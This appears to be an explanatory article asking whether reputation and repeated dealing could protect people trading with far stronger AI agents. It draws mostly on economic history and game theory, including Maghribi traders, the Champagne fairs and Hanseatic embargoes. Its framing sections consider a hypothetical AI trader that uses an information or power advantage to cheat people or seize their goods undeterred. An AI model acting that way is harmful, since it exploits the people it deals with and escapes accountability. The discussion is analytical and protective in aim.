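# Can reputation and repeated dealing protect humans who trade with far stronger AI agents?

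## What problem do reputation and repeated dealing solve?

Traders use reputation and repeated dealing to keep one another honest where no court can. A trader behaves well because cheating would lose it later business, either with the partner it cheated or with everyone who hears about it. Merchants have long used both to trade across borders without a court, ruler or other third party that could compel both sides. AI agents, programs that can search, bargain and pay on someone's behalf, have now begun to trade too. It is an open question whether reputation and repeated dealing would still protect people trading with an AI agent that has far more information and power than they do.

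Kenya's rose exports show the ordinary case. A grower sends roses by air to a wholesaler abroad, who pays after they arrive, when the grower can no longer withhold them. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) explain in *The Value of Relationships* that the wholesaler can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in bad condition. The grower can claim the opposite, and roses perish too quickly for a court to settle the matter. Of the 74 growers in their 2008 survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery schedules.

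### The commitment problem

Suppose a shipment costs the grower 1 to produce, is worth 3 to the wholesaler and sells for 2. The grower decides whether to ship, and the wholesaler then decides whether to pay.

| | Wholesaler pays | Wholesaler refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Grower ships** | grower 1, wholesaler 1 | grower −1, wholesaler 3 |
| **Grower does not ship** | both 0 | both 0 |

Once the roses have arrived, the wholesaler gets 1 by paying and 3 by refusing. A grower who foresees the refusal doesn't ship the roses, because shipping them would yield −1 and keeping them yields 0. Both sides therefore get 0, although each could have had 1. This is a commitment problem, in which a trade that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to do its part later.

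Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, uses the same game, which game theorists call the one-sided prisoner's dilemma, and traces the problem to timing. In any exchange "some time elapses between the quid and the quo", so whoever performs last can renege. Lenders face this risk with borrowers, workers with employers, and merchants with the agents they send abroad.

Changing whether the buyer pays before or after delivery only moves the risk from one side to the other. In *Poultry in Motion*, Antràs and Foley (2015) examined roughly $7 billion of sales, mostly of poultry, by one American food exporter to customers in more than 140 countries. Customers paid in advance for 42.4% of sales by value, and so bore the risk that the exporter would send something other than what they had ordered. For another 41.3%, they paid after the goods arrived, and the exporter bore the risk that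 they would default. Banks handled the payments for the rest.

These terms depended heavily on past dealings. Cash in advance made up 59.4% of business with customers whose purchases to date totaled less than $25,000, but only 10.7% with those above $5 million. Antràs and Foley also found that individual customers moved away from prepayment as the relationship grew, so the gap is probably not due only to bad customers dropping out early.

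### What repetition changes

Suppose the grower ships every season as long as the wholesaler has always paid, and never ships again after one refusal. The threat to stop shipping is believable, because a grower who expects no more payments does better by keeping the roses. A wholesaler that refuses to pay now gets 3 once but loses 1 in every later season.

The weight of those later seasons depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of gain next season. It reflects both impatience and the chance that dealings end. For example, a perfectly patient trader who sees a 10% chance each season that dealings will end before the next has a δ of 0.9. At that δ, a gain of 1 every season, starting now, has a present value of 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

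The general result about such situations is the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state and extend in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Under this theorem, if a game repeats without end and the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other players could force on it can arise as an equilibrium, a pattern of play from which no player gains by departing alone. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players move at once. When the discount factor δ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat in every round. At 1/2 many others appear, including steady cooperation backed by the threat to cheat forever after a breach.

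So honest trade is possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the rose trade, a grower who expects the wholesaler to refuse payment never ships, so the wholesaler never gets the chance to prove otherwise. This is also an equilibrium, however patient both are. Other equilibria are lopsided. With the payoffs in the table, the wholesaler could refuse payment in slightly fewer than half of all seasons, and the grower would still do better by shipping than by stopping, because shipping would bring in a little more than zero on average. The theorem gives no reason to expect the fair outcome rather than this one.

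The result also requires that there be no known last season. If both sides know which season is the last, the wholesaler will refuse to pay in it, so the grower will not ship in it. Cooperating in the season before then can't secure any future trade, so that season's deal fails too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can still last through most of a long but finite run of dealings if there is even a small probability that a player is "irrational" and will stick to a strategy at its own expense.

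### The honesty condition

How patient a trader must be to stay honest depends on its payoffs, the chance of detection and its outside option. Let h be its payoff from an honest round and b its payoff from a round of cheating. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that someone notices the cheating, attributes it to the right party and makes it known. Let u be the outside option, what the trader gets each round from other partners, self-supply or force once the other side stops dealing with it.

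A trader that stays honest gets h now and h in every later round, which is worth

h + δh/(1 − δ).

A trader that cheats once gets b now. With probability q the cheat comes out and it receives u in each round from then on. With probability 1 − q nobody finds out and it goes on receiving h. The total is

b + δ[qu + (1 − q)h]/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. The term δh/(1 − δ) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

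b − h ≤ δq(h − u)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from one cheat, and the right side is the expected future loss. The same inequality applies to a trader that plans to cheat in every round until somebody catches it.

For the wholesaler, h = 1 and b = 3, so the gain is 2. Suppose it has nowhere else to buy roses, so u = 0, and let δ = 0.9. Then δ/(1 − δ) is 9 and the right-hand side is 9q. The condition holds if q is at least 2/9, which means growers can keep this wholesaler honest by exposing about 22% of its cheating.

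Now let u = 0.9, because the wholesaler can do almost as well without this grower and loses only 0.1 a round if exposed. The right-hand side is 0.9q, which cannot exceed 0.9 even if every cheat is detected. The gain from cheating is still 2, so no detection probability is high enough to deter it. At u = 0.5, a q of 0.44 is enough, but above a u of about 0.78 even certain detection is not. A more patient wholesaler might still behave, since with u = 0.9 and certain detection a δ of about 0.95 would be enough. Once u equals h, patience makes no difference because the wholesaler loses nothing if exposed.

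An information advantage lowers q, because people who trade with someone far better informed may be unable to see that they have lost out. A power advantage raises u, because people who trade with someone far more powerful may see the loss but be unable to do anything about it. Inspection or record-keeping can raise a low q but won't reduce a high u. Greif points out that a knowledge gap can also prevent trade. If only one side knows whether a deal is worth making, and would gain by lying about it, the other has no reason to take its word.

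The wholesaler's outside option, u, also depends on who punishes it for cheating. Under bilateral punishment it loses only the victim's business, so u is close to h if a dozen other growers would still supply it. Under multilateral punishment it loses the business of everyone who hears of the cheating, and u may fall towards zero. The two worked cases could therefore describe the same wholesaler, punished by one grower or by all of them. However, a high q is harder to achieve under multilateral punishment, because the news has to reach strangers and they have to believe it. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, reconstructs a coalition that used multilateral punishment among the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century.

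There is some data on each part of the condition. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships*, a summary of the Kenyan study by its two authors, explains how they measured the value of future trade from the temptations that sellers resisted. Rose prices at auction in the Netherlands soar before Valentine's Day. A grower who delivers roses to a regular buyer for $10,000 when they would have sold for $25,000 at auction must value the relationship at $15,000 or more. By this method, the average relationship is worth at least 20% of its yearly turnover. Here the seller is the one tempted, but the logic is the same. News of misconduct travels slowly among growers and buyers spread around the world, so most of that value has to come from the pair's future trade with each other.

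Evidence on the outside option comes from Vietnam in the 1990s, where private firms had no legal means to enforce contracts. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, found that firms were more willing to sell on credit to customers who would have trouble finding another supplier, that is, customers with a low u. Customers whom a firm had met through business networks also got more credit. This advantage lasted even after the supplier had its own experience of the customer, when information from the network should have mattered less. McMillan and Woodruff take this as a sign that the networks also punish defaulters. These findings are correlations from a survey, but they are consistent with the inequality.

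The inequality leaves out part of reputation, namely what traders come to believe about a partner's character. When violence followed Kenya's election of December 2007, growers in the affected regions lost half their workers on average and could not fill every order. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that these growers favoured buyers they had dealt with for a moderate length of time, although growers who cared only about the money at stake in future trade should have served their oldest and most valuable buyers first. Their explanation is that an old buyer already trusted the grower and would read little into one missed delivery, whereas a newer buyer was still deciding whether to trust the grower.

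### Fraud and seizure

In all of these cases, the injured party can refuse to trade. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) distinguishes "peaceful theft", or fraud, in which a cheat exploits the gap between payment and delivery, from "violent theft", or seizure, in which the stronger party overpowers the weaker and takes what it wants. Under seizure, the weaker party no longer chooses whether an encounter takes place, and a boycott only withholds sales from someone who was not going to pay anyway.

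The weaker side's protection then depends largely on exit, its ability to take its goods, labour or custom out of the stronger side's reach. Leeson observes that a boycott still works if the strong party stays in one place and the weak can move. It fails when the strong are mobile and the weak are not, as with the armed caravans and settled villages he studied in nineteenth-century west central Africa. People generally know when someone has robbed them, so detection is seldom the problem in such cases. In the honesty condition, q is close to 1, but u is too high for that to matter.

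### For whom does the AI trade?

An AI agent that bargains for a company differs from one that trades on its own account, even if the software is identical. Where a court can make the company answer for its agent's deals, the company is the trader whose losses count, and a shared enforcer stands behind the bargain. Suppose the court imposes a penalty worth F today on every cheat that comes out. The condition becomes

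b − h ≤ q[F + δ(h − u)/(1 − δ)].

In the case that looked hopeless, with u = 0.9, a penalty of 1.1 restores honesty if detection is certain. If only half of all cheating is detected, the penalty has to be 3.1. A court can therefore make up for a high outside option, but only when someone discovers the cheating and can prove it. Customers would still have the information problem if a company's agent knows far more than they do.

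An agent trading on its own account would hold its own funds and keep its own gains, and no person or company would be answerable for it. Unless a court could penalize the agent itself, F would be zero, and people would have only reputation and repeated dealing to protect them. People would be only somewhat better off if a company owned the agent but had too little money to pay the penalty or could not control what the agent does.

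AI agents in late 2026 are mostly shopping assistants that buy for people. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that OpenAI's new Wallet lets agents complete purchases within limits the customer sets. When Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or at least a suitable suggestion. Only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. According to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026), autonomous agents made under 1% of transactions that weekend.

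A trader that far exceeds humans in knowledge, planning and the ability to use force is hypothetical, and an agent might gain these advantages at different times. It could know much more than its customers about what it sells them, and so face a low q, well before it could do without their business or take their goods.

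## How did medieval merchants trade across borders without a common court?

A medieval merchant who cheated a trading partner had to answer to other people as well. Among the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, these were the other members of the group. At the Champagne fairs, according to one theory, it was a judge who kept a record of unpaid debts. Across much of Europe, it was the merchant's own town, which had to pay if he didn't. Historians disagree about how closely economists' accounts fit the Maghribi and Champagne cases.

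### The Maghribi coalition

The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the Muslim west, which included Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt. A Maghribi in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could save himself a voyage by having a fellow trader in Palermo sell his goods there. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Historians know about these dealings mainly from the many business letters in the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God.

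Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the Maghribi traders controlled their agents through a coalition. Members hired only other members, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, his own agents could cheat him without losing their good name. Members spread news of cheating by letter. According to a count that Greif (2012) cites in *The Maghribi traders*, about 15% of the letters' content concerns the conduct of other traders, second only to reports of transactions.

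Traders accused Abun ben Sadaqa, a merchant in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi's money, and others who had no part in the quarrel stopped working with him. He complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". He eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his circle of partners.

Greif's 1993 model uses pay to explain why a merchant would turn away a capable agent who never harmed him. All agents in the model are equally prone to cheat. Each merchant hires an agent, pays him, and decides after each venture whether to keep him. The two may also have to part for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade routes.

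The honesty condition gives the lowest pay that will keep an agent honest. If cheating always comes out, so that q = 1, the condition rearranges to

h ≥ (1 − δ)b + δu.

Suppose an agent could make 10 by running off with a cargo, and δ is 0.9. Inside the coalition nobody hires a known cheat, so u is 0 and pay of 1 a season is enough to keep the agent honest. Isolated merchants have to pay more because they know only how their own agents have behaved, so a cheat can find work with someone else. If a dismissed cheat could expect to work four seasons in five at the same pay, h, then u is 0.8h and the lowest sufficient pay is about 3.6. A venture that earns 3 before the agent's pay is therefore worth undertaking only inside the coalition.

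Pay also explains why the boycott holds. Suppose there is a 10% chance each season that a merchant and his agent have to part. An honest agent finds another employer in the coalition at once, so he can still expect to earn 1 a season. A known cheat who finds work can't expect another job when that one ends. The next season is therefore worth only 0.81 as much to him as this one, instead of 0.9, and a merchant would have to pay him 1.9 a season to keep him honest. Merchants prefer the honest agent because he is cheaper. The boycott can hold even if nobody punishes merchants who break it or believes that a man who cheated once has a worse character than anyone else.

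All of this depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they expect only the victim to punish cheating, a known cheat has as much to lose in his next job as any other agent. He therefore costs no more to hire, and other merchants have no reason to refuse him. Greif thinks the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa expected this, so they relied on bilateral punishment and courts. He attributes the difference partly to culture, since Jewish and Muslim teaching both made members of a community responsible for one another's wrongs.

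A Maghribi agent who cheated also risked more than his job. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the documents worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century. An agent who also traded for himself had goods with other members and was owed money by them, and they could withhold payment if they thought he had cheated.

News could also harm people who had done nothing wrong. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, Samhun ben Da'ud, a trader in Tunisia, asked a correspondent in Fustat to pay two of his creditors there. The correspondent didn't pay, and the creditors wrote letters condemning Samhun. He complained that the letters had reached everyone and were ruining his reputation. If Samhun's account is true, he suffered for someone else's default. Errors like this weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest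 trader may lose his business anyway.

### The dispute over the documents

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected most of this account. They argued that the Maghribis used courts. Jewish courts heard most of their civil cases, and court officials could hand a debtor over to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make him pay. Business friends did cooperate informally, but more often than not they also formed partnerships, which set out each side's investment, its share of profits and losses, and the dates for presenting accounts. Maghribis also went into business with outsiders, which does not fit well with a closed coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed.

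Some of the argument is about the translation of Abun's letter. In the English version, the accusation against him comes from a "court", and Edwards and Ogilvie treated the damage to his reputation as a supplement to legal action. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, and that a court of law had a different name.

Other examples can be read in more than one way, however they are translated. Khalluf ben Musa, a trader in Palermo, sold another man's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the other man, although the law didn't require it. He was planning to do less business with him, so Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation among traders generally. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership without trouble.

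Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, found little evidence that these merchants took disputes with their agents to court. The documents reflect thousands of agency relations, but fewer than six court documents might concern a dispute with an agent. A random sample of 10% of all the documents contained no trade-related legal action among Maghribis beyond those in the court documents. About 75% of agency relations had no legal contract, and most of those without one were "formal friendships", in which two traders served as each other's agents without pay.

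In his later reply, Greif counts six to ten Muslim agents and partners in the documents Edwards and Ogilvie cite, and at least 550 Maghribi ones. Outsiders therefore made up less than 2% of the total. In Genoa, by contrast, foreigners carried or received at least 18% of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The model also allows for a few outsiders. An outsider can't expect other members to hire him later, so he needs higher pay to stay honest, and a merchant will use him only when the venture is profitable enough to cover that pay.

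The counts are good evidence against the claim that courts were the main way of controlling agents, but weaker evidence for a coalition. Two friends who exchange services without a contract may behave well only because each needs the other, which is bilateral punishment. Greif acknowledges that a shortage of lawsuits is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that courts were useless or that they were so effective that few agents dared to cheat. Edwards and Ogilvie add that records of Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, did not have to be deposited in the storeroom. Greif points out that many Arabic legal papers ended up there anyway.

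A coalition requires traders to react to cheating that didn't affect them, and a few letters describe such reactions. Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After appealing to a court several times without result, the merchant threatened to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". Yahya wrote that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were conspiring to keep it. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the hostility was about debts of his father's estate and that the case shows a working legal system. Greif argues that it was all one quarrel, that the court had failed to make Yahya pay, and that Yahya mostly wanted the court to clear his name.

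The two sides are now closer than their tone suggests. In the 2012 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally, but they hold that the evidence is too thin to say how important the courts were. Greif says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. The letters show fairly clearly that an accused trader could lose business with people he hadn't cheated. Scholars still dispute how often this happened, how much the courts contributed, and whether the Maghribis differed from Italian merchants.

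### A judge without force

Merchants in a large trading community struggle to keep track of everyone by letter. At the Champagne fairs, where merchants from northern and southern Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, a trader could sell poor goods to a stranger and leave before anyone noticed. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge could help if he had no power over merchants who had gone home. Their model draws on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that merchants are supposed to have developed and applied among themselves.

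The model makes trust as difficult as possible. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows how a new partner has behaved before. Left to themselves, they all cheat. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who can't force anyone to do anything, and each round of trade goes as follows:

1. Each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
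3. A trader whose partner cheated him can complain, at some cost to himself, but only if he paid the fee in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge records any refusal, and from then on nobody will deal honestly with him.

The fee solves a problem common to all boycotts, which is that people have to go to some trouble to find out whom to avoid. Here traders check because if they didn't, they would lose the right to complain, and a partner who knew this would cheat them. The record can be very simple, since traders only need to know whether a stranger owes anything, not his history, and they can ask in one place.

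Let h be what an honest round leaves a trader after the fee, and let F be what it costs a cheat to settle a judgment. The system works if

b − h ≤ F ≤ δh/(1 − δ).

The first inequality makes the penalty large enough to deter cheating, and the second keeps it small enough that a cheat would rather pay it than give up all future trade. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or no victim would report a cheat. Removing F from the middle leaves the honesty condition with q = 1 and u = 0, so a good enough record gives strangers the same protection as a community in which everyone knows who has cheated and shuns every cheat.

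Milgrom and colleagues give a rather extreme example. An honest trade is worth 1 and cheating is worth 7. The fee is a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever a cheat pays is lost in the transfer. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his gain and gives the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. At a δ of 0.9, the cheat's future trade is also worth 6, so he is just willing to pay. If δ were any lower, he would refuse and the system would collapse.

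A judge whose reports can ruin a trader can also use that power to demand bribes. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays him. Traders in their model expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time, so they refuse and sit out the round. The judge then loses his fee, so he earns more by staying honest.

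This protection requires traders to be more patient than the record does. With the numbers above, a trader who refuses to pay keeps future trade worth 6. If he pays a very small bribe, cheats his partner and never trades honestly again, he makes almost 6.7. He would pay, and extortion would succeed even though the record was good enough to deter ordinary cheating. Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder still to stop a judge from hiding a genuine judgment for money, because the cheat can share his gains with the judge, and they do not solve that problem.

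Greif, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, also questions whether the fairs worked this way. He asks how a judge could have known who anyone was when documents were easy to forge and merchants often traded through agents. Nothing in the model would stop a local peasant from coming to the fair once, borrowing money and disappearing. Milgrom and colleagues themselves write that the fairs controlled entry and could lock up a cheat. Greif argues that fear of prison would then have kept cheats away, whatever other merchants thought of them.

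Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Almendares (2025) notes in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* that some researchers doubt the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom, North and Weingast's model is therefore better evidence of what a record-keeper could do than of actual medieval practice.

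### Towns that paid for their members

Greif explains trade between strangers by what he calls the community responsibility system. Many towns in late medieval Europe governed themselves. Their members knew one another, and their courts could seize property only inside the town. If a merchant from one town failed to repay a debt in another, the lender's court asked the borrower's town for compensation. If that town refused, the court seized the goods of any of the town's merchants within reach. In the early 1130s, for example, Henry I of England allowed Londoners who were owed unpaid debts to take pledges from the borough, village or county where the debtor lived.

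Greif's model of this system addresses a problem that the judge's record leaves open. Merchants retire, so each one's dealings have a known last round, and the fear of losing future trade can't keep him honest. But a town always has younger merchants who want to keep borrowing abroad, so its court will compensate the lender and fine the defaulter if future trade is worth more to the town than the cost of the dispute. The lender's court must also gain more from continued lending than from keeping all the foreign goods it could seize. When both conditions hold, courts that care only about their own townspeople still have reason to treat foreigners fairly.

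Lenders needed to know a borrower's real name and town, but not his past. Most commoners had no surname, and a borrower who meant to cheat would lie about who he was. In Greif's model, the borrower's town solves this by paying for an office in the lender's town to vouch for the identity of the borrower's townsmen.

The documentary evidence for this system is stronger than for the other two. By 1256, English towns with 65% of the country's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention the practice. The charters and treaties show what the rules were, and letters show officials acting on them. Greif acknowledges that other institutions may also have supported trade between strangers, and that nobody has yet established how important each was.

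The system relied on seizing innocent people's goods, which gave those people good reason to want the real defaulter to pay. Under the charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a member whose default led to the seizure of someone else's goods had to compensate the owner or lose his property and his place in the town.

Greif argues that the system began to decline in the late thirteenth century because of the growth in trade and towns that it had encouraged. In larger towns, fewer people knew one another well enough to vouch for each other. As the number of towns grew, each had more alternatives if one partner stopped trading with it, which means a higher u. Townspeople also became more diverse in wealth and occupation, and support for collective liability weakened. Greif (1997), in *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions*, adds that people moved between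 towns more often.

Community responsibility declined slowly. Of the 139 letters about economic matters in the mayor of London's surviving correspondence from 1324 to 1333, 59 still mention it. States gradually replaced it, where they could, with a system in which each person answered for his own debts under the law of the territory.

### Conditions for success

All of these arrangements depended on people knowing who they were dealing with. A cheat who could take a new name and start again would have had little to fear from letters, records or his home town. When other Maghribis turned against Abun, he signed his letter with the name of his birthplace in North Africa to remind them that he was one of them.

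News of cheating also had to spread. The Maghribis relied on letters, while Florence recorded its decisions in disputes with other towns in a book on public display. Merchants only needed to be able to find out about someone before hiring him or lending him money, which is also the purpose of online ratings.

Reputation could keep an agent honest only if the future business he stood to lose was worth more than what he could gain by cheating. Greif notes that the few agency disputes to reach a court involved unusually strong temptations. One man sent his partner no accounts or money for about ten years while making a large profit trading with Byzantine merchants. In another case, Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Fustat with a very large sum in goods, and the brother became an alchemist's pupil. If the brother no longer meant to trade, he had little reason to protect his reputation as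 a trader.

Finally, the parties had to be of roughly equal strength. No single Maghribi was so rich or so well armed that he could ignore the rest, and a town that seized foreign goods had its own merchants abroad, whose goods could be seized too. The Muslim authorities in Fustat were under no such constraint. When the alchemist fled his debts, they suspected Abraham's brother of helping him, confiscated Abraham's goods and arrested his son and another relative, who both died after torture. Abraham's brother got the goods back by paying a bribe. Merchants elsewhere formed guilds partly to protect themselves against rulers, but Abraham's family had no comparable protection.

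## Did reputation restrain rulers who could seize traders' goods?

A medieval ruler could take a foreign merchant's goods, or stand by while his own subjects took them, and the merchant could rarely resist. But most rulers of trading towns stayed where they were and wanted merchants to return and pay tolls. Whether this restrained a ruler depended on how much he would lose if a merchant he had robbed stayed away.

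Rulers knew that insecurity drove away trade. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in the English port of Boston accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodging, beat the lender and five others, put them in the stocks, and robbed the rest. Edward I complained in 1283 that "many merchants are put off from coming to this land". Greif points out in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* that a ruler who merely promised protection faced a commitment problem.

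### Why a lone boycott fails

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used a repeated game to work out when the threat of lost trade would deter a ruler from abusing merchants. In their model, a city collects tolls and spends part of the money on protecting merchants. It can save money by leaving some merchants unprotected, and this choice represents every kind of abuse, including confiscation. A merchant's only remedy is to stop trading there.

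That remedy gets weaker as trade grows. Suppose that when x merchants visit, a season's trade is worth 2x − x²/1000. Each new arrival adds less than the one before, and trade peaks at 1,000, the efficient volume, when 1,000 merchants come. The city takes 10% of the value in tolls and spends 5% on protection, so at the peak it keeps 50 a season. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 1 in every later season costs it 9 today.

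Leaving one merchant unprotected saves the city 0.05. If he never comes back, trade falls by only 0.001, because the other 999 take over nearly all his business. The lost revenue is worth 0.00045 today, less than a hundredth of the saving. If only 100 merchants came, leaving one unprotected would save the city 0.095 and cost it 0.81. A lone merchant can therefore protect himself only while trade is small. With 1,000 merchants, the city does nearly as well without him, so u has risen almost to h in the honesty condition.

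It helps little if a cheated merchant's friends leave too. If nine of them join him, the city loses 0.045, which is still less than it saved. Greif and colleagues prove that when there are very many merchants, the city still gains by cheating a few if only their contacts react, however many contacts each victim has.

An embargo by all 1,000 merchants would cost the city 450. Merchants could organize one through a guild, an association that collected complaints, announced embargoes and in many towns had power over its members. The guild would not even have to notice every offence. If it noticed the abuse of a single merchant only once in a thousand times, the expected loss would still be 0.45, nine times what the city saved. In general, the threat works if

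c ≤ δ(τ − c)/(1 − δ),

where τ is the toll and c the cost of protection, both as shares of the value of trade. The city now has to weigh its average revenue per merchant, not the tiny amount that the last merchant adds.

However, an embargo makes merchants scarce, so the city has more to gain from treating the remaining ones well. It can therefore credibly offer good terms to any merchant who breaks the embargo. With the numbers above, up to 941 merchants could keep trading safely with no protection except their own threats to leave. So the city could cheat the other 59, saving about 3 and losing only about 1.6 in future revenue. To deter this, the guild has to stop its own members from breaking the embargo.

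Greif argues that this explains why powerful rulers let foreign merchants organize, hold courts and elect consuls. A guild strong enough to punish a ruler made his promises believable, which brought in more trade and more tolls. If guilds had only bargained for a larger share of the profits, rulers would have had little reason to encourage them.

Theorists disagree about how much internal discipline a guild needed. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the model and found that guilds had to be able to restrict membership but did not need to force members to observe an embargo.

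### The embargoes of Bruges

Bruges, in Flanders, was a centre of trade between northern and southern Europe. German merchants there obtained extensive privileges in 1252 and formed a Kontor, a local office led by six elected aldermen. Bruges repeatedly violated the privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation, Bruges agreed to new terms.

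Bruges then kept mistreating the Germans but respected other foreign merchants' rights. Greif's explanation is that the Italians and Spaniards had strong organizations, whereas the Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges. It could not stop a merchant in Lübeck or Cologne from trading there during an embargo.

The German towns gained that power through a dispute with Norway. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, a group of towns stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. A chronicler reported that famine forced the Norwegians to make amends.

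The Germans next imposed an embargo on Bruges from 1307 to 1309, this time without the other foreigners, and it succeeded. Bruges kept to the resulting agreements, and trade in Flanders grew for about fifty years. This is the best evidence for the model, because the Germans failed against Bruges, became better organized, and then succeeded against the same city. But it is only one comparison, and other things also changed in the 25 years between the embargoes.

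The towns' association, the Hansa, imposed another embargo on Flanders in 1358, mainly because Bruges would not compensate Germans for losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. Any town or merchant that broke the embargo faced permanent exclusion. Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, a Hansa member that refused them, and to Kampen, a non-member that accepted. According to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, grain became scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands.

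In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie are more skeptical of the embargo. They point out that smugglers from Hanseatic and other towns weakened it, and that Flemish rulers later rewarded the main embargo-breakers, Kampen and Nuremberg, with extensive privileges. These rewards gave merchants a reason to break the next embargo. Dessí and Ogilvie accept that even a partial embargo could hurt, as this one hurt Flanders. The outcome suggests that an embargo could work despite smuggling if it stopped enough trade and the city had trouble replacing that trade.

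Embargoes did not always make a ruler trustworthy. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants. Genoa declared an embargo and enforced it strictly. When a sick merchant took the shortest way home through the city, his father had to explain the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise. In 1344 the ruler promised compensation and better treatment, and Genoese merchants returned in large numbers. They were then robbed, with losses of 200,000 lire, and many died. A later ruler invited the Italians to return but couldn't give them the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away. The boycott limited further losses, but it had not protected the merchants who trusted the earlier ruler's promise.

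### Did guilds provide security?

In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) argues that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. They obtained exclusive rights to trade, kept others out and gave part of the profits to the rulers who enforced those rights. That share of the profits gives rulers a different motive for welcoming guilds. Dessí and Ogilvie add that most merchant guilds were local and had little to do with foreign trade, so protection from foreign rulers can't be the main reason they arose.

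Greif accepts part of this. He argues that a guild's monopoly at home helped it discipline members, because a merchant who broke an embargo could lose his share of the monopoly profits. He also says the Hansa later used its power to crush rival traders. The two sides disagree more about whether guilds expanded trade. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a security agreement in 1161. It then rose to 1,057 lire a year, although the agreement cut customs duties by only two percentage points. Ogilvie points instead to Bergen, where trade expanded and Dutch merchants arrived after the Norwegian crown began to reduce the Hansa's privileges in 1440. Both could be right, since an organization that protects its members can also keep competitors out.

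Ogilvie's other objection is that public authorities, not guilds, provided most of the security. In 1148 the ruler of Champagne said he would not tolerate attacks on merchants travelling to his fairs, because they threatened "the ruin of my fairs". He and his successors protected all merchants, guild members or not. This counts against the claim that guilds were necessary, but it also suggests that the prospect of future trade could restrain a ruler by itself. An attack on the road might frighten away merchants who had never met the victim, and the ruler would then lose much more than one man's custom. Other merchants are less likely to be scared off when the ruler can single out one group and leave the rest alone.

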